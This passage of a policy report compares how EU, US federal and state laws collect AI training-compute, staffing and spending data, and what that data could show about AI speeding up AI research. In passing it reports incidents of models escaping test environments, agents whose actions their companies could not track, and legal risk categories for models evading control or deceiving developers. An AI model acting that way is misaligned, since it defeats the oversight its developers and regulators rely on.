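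The sample-task figure could help estimate how much compute a company's researchers use when they run its models. It measures the compute a finished model needs for a task such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the form's example value is 5.1×10^17 FLOP. If a company's coding assistant needed that much compute for the task and generated 1 trillion tokens for the company's researchers in a month, it would use about 5×10^24 FLOP. This would be an underestimate, since coding assistants also read long files before they write anything. Cunningham and colleagues had no data for this sort of figure. However, the form gives only the compute per task and has no field for how much the company's own researchers use the model.

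### When the regulator may ask for the file

The provider keeps the form, and the AI Office has to request the items it wants. Under the Code, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only items strictly necessary for the AI Office's tasks at that time. National authorities must request these items through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive a smaller set of items without asking. If they request more information they need to understand the model or comply with the law, the model provider normally has 14 days to answer.

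The AI Office may therefore not have a complete set of forms. It should have a notice for each model above the threshold, and it does have some information that providers supplied informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025, which the European Commission prefers as a first step before using its formal powers. The document does not specify whether these talks have covered compute.

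The Commission can request more information than the form covers. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition, it may ask for a provider's documentation and for "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A provider that answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly risks a fine. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own tasks.

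It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power to ask for research compute, staff numbers or spending. It can request information only to assess compliance, and providers have no duty to explain the causes of AI progress. But providers of the largest models must assess systemic risks, including loss of control, and the Commission could argue that this assessment is incomplete unless the provider knows how much its AI systems speed up its own research. A provider might reply that a risk assessment does not require a full account of its budget.

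*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, to the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026.

The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The rules for these tests took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Testing a finished model can show what it can do, but not how many failed experiments came before it. It is also a poor way to check a claim about training compute, because two developers can reach the same ability with very different amounts of compute.

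In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute. The consistency checks above would catch a careless provider, but a provider that wanted to mislead could report false numbers that agree with each other. An employee could expose the deception, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for such reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

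### What the public receives

Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the official template's three sections, which cover general information about the provider, model and data; the sources of the data; and how the provider processed the data. If training continues after release, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification.

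The template is designed to help copyright holders and support data protection law. A provider must state which kinds of data it used and whether they came from public datasets, licensed collections, web crawling, users or AI models. It must also describe how it dealt with copyright and illegal content.

The summary gives the amount of training data only as a broad range. For text, the template has three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, and the top one has no upper limit. The 18-trillion-token model in the worked case above would fall in the same range as a model trained on ten times as much data, so nobody could use the summary to estimate its training compute.

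Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet. A list would help researchers identify which models are classified as having systemic risk, but it would not reliably show which models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add a smaller model because of its other characteristics and can leave out a larger one if it accepts the provider's arguments. Article 52 also does not require the list to include compute figures.

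### The first requests

The Commission sent its first binding requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq instead dates the requests to 29 August and counts more than 30 recipients of the training data requests alone.

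The accounts agree that some requests concerned model safety and security, the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. They also agree that the others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

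On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every such breach, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. None of these accounts mentions training compute, but they only outline the requests, which could have included a question about it.

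The November questions also show that a regulator's information can be patchy even when companies have to report. Providers must tell the AI Office about serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The gaps are likely to be larger for compute, because providers keep those files until someone asks for them.

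### The six tests applied to the EU record

The EU record contributes to two of the five data series that an attribution study needs. It covers part of research compute, and it combines training compute with evaluation results, which helps to measure progress. It has no systematic data on research staff, spending or the use of AI in research. Each file describes one model, so an experiment that isn't part of a released model has no file.

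Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still publish the training-content summary. To qualify, they must make the model's parameters public, so outsiders can count them but may not know how much data or compute the developer used. The exemption matters because small models that match older, larger ones are good evidence of algorithmic progress, and many of them fall below the threshold.

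It is less clear whether the rules cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they can apply to a model used internally if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model only to write code for its next commercial one. The developer could argue that its customers never depend on the unreleased model, while the Commission could argue that the commercial model would not exist without it. Such models are particularly important for attribution studies because they provide the AI assistance.

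All providers use the Commission's definitions of training compute, but they choose their own methods of estimating it. Under Article 53, the Commission can adopt a delegated act, a binding technical rule, on how to measure and calculate compute and energy so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". No such act existed when the Code's form was written, so each provider has to describe its own method. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one since. Providers that have not signed the Code may organise their records differently, as long as they satisfy the Commission that they comply.

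The AI Office can obtain compute to two significant figures, but the Commission's 30% margin of error applies to the underlying estimate. Chip-days are easier to count, yet the form allows providers to round them to one significant figure. A provider whose chip time rose by 7%, from 1.4×10^5 to 1.5×10^5 days, could record 1×10^5 and then 2×10^5, which looks like a doubling. A more exact entry would take almost no extra work, since the provider normally knows how many chips it used and for how long.

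Providers add new entries when they release or update a model, not on a fixed schedule. The saved versions of a form could partly make up for this, because each has a date. If a model's training compute is listed as 3.0×10^25 FLOP in one version and 3.6×10^25 FLOP in another a year later, the provider added about 0.6×10^25 FLOP in that year, or between 0.5×10^25 and 0.7×10^25 after allowing for rounding. The subtraction works only if the provider estimated both figures in the same way. A 30% error in the first figure alone would be 0.9×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the difference between the two.

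Ten years of saved versions would make a good archive, but it starts late. According to the European Commission's FAQ, models released before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before the cut-off and GPT-5 a few days after it. A researcher who wanted to know how much less training compute GPT-5 took would need files on both models, but OpenAI does not yet have to keep one for GPT-4.5. A provider that withdraws an old model before August 2027 may never have to produce a file for it. The archive could therefore lack many of the models released when AI gave researchers little help, which an attribution study needs as its baseline.

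AI Office staff could obtain enough information to study algorithmic progress across several companies, provided they could justify each request as part of their supervisory work. Article 78 of the Act would require them to keep the answers confidential. Researchers outside the Commission have no right to request a provider's file. Even companies that build products on a model receive no compute figure and only a range for its number of parameters.

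## What the United States collected under the 2023 executive order

Federal officials were questioning companies about their largest AI models in January 2024, a year and a half before the EU's duties began. President Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to collect information, and a mandatory survey collected some. A proposed rule would have required quarterly reports, but it was not final when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Accounts of the American scheme often treat the order, the survey and the proposed rule as one.

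### The order and the survey

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. First, companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to keep the government informed about their training activities, the ownership of their models' weights, their security measures and the results of red-team tests. The order used this term for general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Second, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, a group of machines networked closely enough to work on one job, had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

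Until Commerce defined its own thresholds, the order set them at 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Under a separate provision, Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. Those reports had to identify the customer and state that the run existed, but did not have to give its size.

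BIS, the Commerce agency in charge, issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning such models had to answer. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of reporting three days after BIS issued the survey.

It is less clear what BIS asked. In a later Federal Register notice, BIS said the survey gathered information the order required, but did not include the questions or the number of companies that answered. BIS did direct readers to a government website with earlier surveys approved under its general clearance for industry studies, so the questionnaire may be public even though the answers are confidential.

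The survey went out before even METR's baseline for Anthropic begins, so the answers could supply the early baseline that the EU's archive may lack.

### The proposed quarterly rule

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports. The rule would have required them from any American company or resident that carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS intended to cover the biological models in a separate survey.

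Suppose a company planned in March to carry out a run of 3×10^26 operations between July and September. It would have gone through these steps:

1. By 15 April, the company emails BIS a notice of the run. The notice covers everything it plans to do before 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to submit a revised version. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days but may ask for more time.
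4. The company sends new notices by 15 July and 15 October, which cover the run again as it starts and finishes.
5. If the company has no further large runs or new clusters, it confirms this each quarter for seven quarters, from the following January to July of the year after. It can then stop reporting until it has something new to declare.

The overlapping notices would have let BIS compare a company's plans with what it did. But a notice only had to identify the run, not give its size.

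Any further detail depended on the questions in the second step. The rule required BIS to ask about four topics:

- current and planned training activities, including how the company protected them
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve them
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

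BIS could have asked for a FLOP figure under the first topic, and the rule also allowed it to ask questions outside the list. A company that had answered the 2024 survey would have needed to report only additions and changes, so the survey would have been the first entry in a continuous record.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The low end was zero because the model threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. BIS put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work every quarter.

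### What cluster reports could have shown

For attribution studies, the cluster reports were the most promising part of the scheme. The legal definitions of training compute leave out most experiments, but every experiment uses chips, so a record of a company's chips gives an upper limit on how much research it can do.

BIS set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. It excluded sparsity, a hardware shortcut that raises a chip's peak speed by skipping zeros. At the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the threshold is equivalent to:

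10^20 / (9.89×10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

There are about 3.15×10^7 seconds in a year, so at 40% utilisation a cluster of this size performs:

10^20 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 1.3×10^27 operations a year

That is enough for about 12 training runs of 10^26 operations, each lasting about a month. If a developer has no other chips, 1.3×10^27 operations is also an upper estimate of its research compute. The absolute limit, with every chip running at peak speed all year, would be about 3.2×10^27.

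The hypothetical developer described earlier used 1.07×10^27 operations for research in a year. If it had owned exactly one cluster at the threshold, the capacity estimate would have been about 18% above that total. The EU count for its released model was 67% below it.

This is an upper estimate because companies also use their chips to serve customers. The share used for customers can change quickly, which makes total capacity a poor guide to growth in research compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's total capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, while its research compute tripled. For the hypothetical company whose staff grew 1.5-fold, M would be 0.89 with the research figure but 0.59 with the capacity figure. BIS would also have needed to ask what share of chip time went to research.

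The threshold was also high. Even at Epoch AI's upper estimate of 100,000 H100s, the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 would have fallen 1% short. A company with two separate clusters of 60,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report, although together they exceed the threshold. BIS did not specify the numerical precision. At the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu use for the H800, about 66,000 chips would have reached the threshold, so two companies with identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

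The order counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS improved on this by proposing to count any machines connected by a fast enough network, which could include several buildings. But it also proposed raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters.

The duty to report a cluster applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed it. Because many developers rent their chips, this would often have been a cloud company. To estimate one developer's compute, an analyst would then have needed to know which customers used the cluster and for how long. The order required reports of each cluster's location and capacity, but the four topics in the proposed rule include neither, so this information too would have depended on what BIS chose to ask.

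### The questions BIS left out

BIS has long surveyed American industries for the armed forces and other agencies. According to its notice, most of these surveys cover employment, financial performance, research and development, investment, and other topics. BIS intended to collect the AI reports under the clearance it used for these surveys.

The usual questions would have supplied much of the data that an attribution study lacks. Answers about employment and research could have provided the number of research staff, and financial answers could have shown how much a company spent on salaries and on chips. That split determines the weight of compute in the model of research effort. None of the four AI topics covers research staff or spending.

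BIS has no standard question about how much a company uses AI in its own research. But some of its surveys include a few industry-specific questions, so it could have added one on, for example, the chip time used by coding assistants. Red-team results would have provided some evidence of progress, but companies design their own tests, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is a poor measure of general ability.

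Figures on staff and spending seem to have been left out deliberately, because of the purpose of the reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the information it sought as vital for ensuring that AI was safe, reliable and resistant to cyberattack. But its notice also called for a continuing assessment of the industry to inform decisions about American competitiveness. Staff and spending figures would have suited that assessment well, and companies already keep them for their accounts.

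### Objections and replies

BIS accepted public comments until 11 October 2024. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, asked BIS to widen the scheme. It warned that quarterly reports might miss a sudden breakthrough and recommended that BIS also request reports at other times. It also called for a voluntary channel for employees and outside experts, reporting standards developed with other groups, and clear criteria for when BIS should share safety information with other bodies.

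BIS had already explained that a quarterly schedule would provide timely information while letting companies plan for the work. A fixed schedule is better for research, because extra reports that companies file only when something unusual happens would be hard to compare with those from ordinary quarters. The channel for employees would have been more useful than these extra reports, because it offered a way to check what companies reported.

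The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued in a policy brief that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority under the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations had used for tangible supply and production problems. BIS read the Act differently in its proposed rule. It pointed out that the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and that makers of military equipment already used AI.

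Mercatus' objection is stronger against some questions than others. Red-team results differ greatly from the production problems for which presidents had used the Act, while chips, staff and investment are much closer to what BIS has always counted. A survey designed for attribution studies might therefore have been easier to defend in court than the one BIS proposed.

BIS also acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. An agency normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule, and BIS had not issued one when the order ended.

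### What remains after the rescission

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the Biden order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Even if BIS had issued its final rule soon after the comment period, companies would probably have sent only one round of notices before the rescission, due on 15 January 2025.

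The proposed AI reporting rule was still listed among the rules at the final stage in the administration's spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence of any plan to adopt it, since the same list included a rule to rescind another Biden policy on AI chips. The administration released its next agenda in early July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), but it is unclear whether the reporting rule is still on it.

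It is also unclear what happened to the survey answers, whether BIS has published totals from them, or whether anyone has requested them under freedom of information law. Rescinding the order did not make the answers public, because the Defense Production Act itself keeps them confidential. The Act still allows BIS to survey industries, so a future administration could send a new questionnaire without reviving Biden's order.

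The six tests give different results for the survey and the proposed rule:

| Test | January 2024 survey | Proposed quarterly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning the largest models | Large runs, including those for unreleased models, and large clusters; no smaller experiments and few foreign developers |
| Definition | Depends on the questionnaire | The same for everyone, but with no method of estimation |
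| Precision | Depends on the questionnaire | Only whether a run or cluster exceeded the threshold, unless BIS asked for more |
| Frequency | Once | Every quarter |
| Continuity | An early baseline with no known follow-up | Updates to the survey answers, with thresholds that BIS expected to change |
| Access | Confidential | Confidential |

The rule's clearest advantage over the EU's system was quarterly reporting, which could have shown a change as fast as the rise in OpenAI's AI spending per researcher while it was happening. The rule also clearly covered unreleased models, which the EU's duties may not cover.

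BIS expected to update the reporting thresholds as technology advanced, partly to limit the number of companies covered. These updates could have created gaps in the data. If BIS had raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a company whose runs stayed at 2×10^26 would have dropped out of the data.

### Later federal measures

None of the main federal measures on AI models since the rescission is known to require regular reports on compute. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process in which companies let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks, and none involves collecting figures on compute, staff or spending. Officials decide which models the order covers by testing the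 models' cyber abilities in a classified process, so a company doesn't need to calculate its training compute to find out whether the order applies.

In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the definition of a frontier model was unsettled. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had not published the framework. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. Reviewers could also ask about compute, but a voluntary review of one model before release would not produce a regular series of data.

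The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and executives from six technology companies, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these layers includes compute data. An auditor might see compute records while checking whether a company monitors its training runs properly, but the accord sets no common audit method.

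Commerce has also used its export powers. In a letter on 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The letter restricted who could use the models but did not set up a system for reporting how Anthropic made them.

The government may also be publishing less about AI progress. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a report that officials told a Commerce-affiliated testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Such reports could have given researchers a measure of progress that did not come from the developers.

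Rules on chips come closer to counting compute. An interim rule of January 2025 introduced reporting on certain higher-risk customers in the chip supply chain, according to Export Compliance Daily. A more recent draft, since withdrawn, would have made export approvals depend partly on how much computing power the buyer requested, PYMNTS reports. Senators have added a measure to the annual defence bill that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. These measures concern sales and exports, so they would provide little information about the chips that American developers use in the United States.

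Commerce issued another chip rule in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It is unclear whether the rule requires any data on computing capacity.

Two unfinished tasks could still change the federal position. The president has asked for a legal definition of "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI, and officials could base it on training compute. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

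Congress may act separately. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could subpoena a developer's records on compute, staff and spending all at once, which BIS never proposed to do. It would probably receive the figures in whatever form each company keeps them, and would have to ask again to learn how they had changed.

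## What California and other US states require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Researchers can read these reports without permission, but the law requires almost none of the information that an attribution study needs. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law, and their versions take effect on 1 January 2027.

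### The contents of a transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires seven items in every report:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
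- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
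- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow its own published safety framework

None of the 11 entries is a figure for compute, staff or spending, and the only date is the release date. Release dates are a poor substitute for training dates for measuring progress. If a company finishes training two models six months apart, then releases the first one month after training and the second six months after training, the releases are 11 months apart and progress appears about half as fast as it was.

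The risk assessments might include test scores, which would help measure progress, but the law requires only summaries and each developer chooses its own tests.

Developers can publish the required information in a system card, and the law encourages them to disclose more. But the law would do little to ensure that a voluntarily disclosed compute figure was accurate. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks, but a wrong figure for training compute would not clearly fall into either category.

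### What the threshold reveals

When a developer publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, this implies that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Suppose the developer's next three models take 1.5×10^26, 6×10^26 and 2.4×10^27 operations. Training compute has grown 16-fold, but a researcher relying on the reports would know only that each model took more than 10^26 operations, and could not calculate the growth rate.

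Even the lower bound is uncertain, because the report does not have to state that the model exceeds the threshold, and a developer may also publish a system card for a smaller model.

The date a company first crossed the threshold would be more informative, because it would show when the company reached a known level of compute. The leading companies probably crossed it too early for the law to record the date. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and time used to train GPT-4.5 imply between 1.2×10^26 and 5.6×10^26 operations, assuming 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, and OpenAI released that model before California passed the law.

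The revenue threshold has the same limitation. A company that publishes the four extra summaries probably earned more than $500 million in the previous year, but this doesn't show how much it spent on research.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the material closest to the research question, but they are confidential. They are due every three months, unless the developer tells the Office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

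Internal use includes a company's use of AI systems in its own research, sometimes before it releases them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives a safety reason for the summaries: the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models.

The summaries are about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

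- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The list does not include faster AI research. An assessment of the third risk, that a model could escape the company's control, could still cover it, because the company would have to consider what work the model does, which systems it can reach and how much of its output people check. The full assessment might therefore describe AI's role in research in some detail, but the developer sends only a summary, and the law doesn't prescribe a format or measurements for that summary.

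For example, a company might report in March that it had assessed whether its coding agents could evade control and considered the risk low because staff reviewed the agents' work. It might report the same in June, even though the agents' share of research work had risen from 5% to 25%. Both summaries could comply with the law. If the increase had made staff review much less reliable, the June summary might be materially misleading, but the company could correct it by describing the weaker review without giving the percentage.

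Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are also exempt from the state's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General may pass safety incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries.

### Redactions and annual reports

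Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company included its training compute in a report and then redacted it, readers could learn that it had removed something of that kind, and the company would still have the figure if there were a later inquiry. But the report does not have to include the figure, so the company could leave it out and avoid both requirements.

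From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither has to publish totals for compute, staff or spending, which the state does not collect.

The incident totals could give a weak indication of how much companies use AI in their own work, because each incident report indicates whether the incident was associated with internal use. A rising count of such incidents might mean that internal use had grown, but it might equally mean that the models had become more dangerous or that companies had become better at noticing problems. The numbers will probably be small, since most kinds of critical incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk materialised. The main exception is a model that deceives its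 developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

### How the bill became narrower

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat offences, so a court would have had to establish that cost to calculate a fine. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and given the Attorney General access to unredacted records.

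SB 53 began as a smaller bill, and amendments narrowed it further before it passed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also ended the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the bill dropped a requirement to disclose testing.

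The most important amendment for attribution studies dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of the models they use internally. The final version requires the confidential summaries instead. The assessments would not have had to measure AI's contribution to research, but outsiders could have compared how companies described it.

The narrower bill still met opposition. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025 and the final version by 29 to 8 in September.

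The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the law's quarterly summaries unnecessary in a joint letter quoted in the committee's analysis. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state, and argued that the law should exempt trade secrets entirely rather than make companies justify each redaction. The security argument is strongest for detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses. A company's total research compute would help a hacker little, though it could be valuable to a competitor.

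Anthropic supported the bill because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also argued that, without a legal minimum, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A duty to report compute would be another disclosure requirement, so it is consistent with Anthropic's first argument.

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto made a case for fuller reporting. It argued that AI companies have the most complete information about their models' risks, and cited the tobacco industry as a warning against leaving that information inside companies. The committee noted that system cards differ so much in detail that some models can appear safer than they are. In SB 53, the Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no standard for how developers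 should assess or measure anything.

Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis would need figures over time on how companies build their models, and SB 53 does not collect them.

### New York's additions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally also had a spending test, which covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version uses California's scope instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

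The transparency report in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) has the same seven items, four summaries and redaction rules as California's. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) lists the statement's contents as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, with no compute figures. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will give researchers an official record of developers above both thresholds. California does not require such a list.

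The more important difference in New York is that the regulator, DIGIT, can ask for more information. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could reasonably argue that it needs training compute figures to check which models the law covers. It would be harder to justify asking about research staff and spending on those grounds.

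DIGIT could also collect compute data through the disclosure statement, which must contain whatever information DIGIT requires. Companies renew the statement only every two years, which is too infrequent for an attribution study, but they must also renew it after a material change. If the form included the compute used to train a company's largest model, a much larger training run might count as such a change.

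Companies may already have the compute figure. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to prepare a memorandum on whether the law covers them and to include their "computing assumptions" in it. The law does not require them to send the memorandum to anyone.

New York also has stricter rules for internal-use summaries. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets DIGIT share the summaries with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing financial regulation platform to share confidential safety reports between states. This would let officials compare what a company told each state, but it would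 not give researchers access.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes DIGIT's annual reports, which start in 2028, as public. They may include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This scope is broader than California's incident totals, and the reports could include aggregate compute figures if DIGIT collected them. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre's staff might be well placed to analyse development data, but they do not need such data to review a safety framework.

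### Illinois's audits

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no duty to report compute, research staff or research spending. Large developers will send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

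The main addition in Illinois SB 315 is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), though MultiState reports that earlier drafts of New York's law included an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a broader move from self-reporting to independent verification.

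The auditor will assess whether a developer substantially complies with the law and examine its internal controls, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois AI Safety Measures Act*. An auditor might need the developer's compute estimates for this, at least for models near the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the developer's duties depend on which models exceed it. The auditor would have no similar reason to examine total research compute, the number of researchers or the split of spending between salaries and chips. It is unclear how far the auditor's right of access extends to such records.

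Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. These could confirm that the developer had classified its models correctly without giving any compute figures. The audits could become more useful if a state later required such figures, since independent auditors would already be checking developers' records.

California passed two further laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. It is unclear whether either law adds compute or development data to what developers must report, or gives auditors access to that data.

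| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, research staff or research spending | Not required | Not required | No known requirement |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | No express provision | Allowed | Unclear |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
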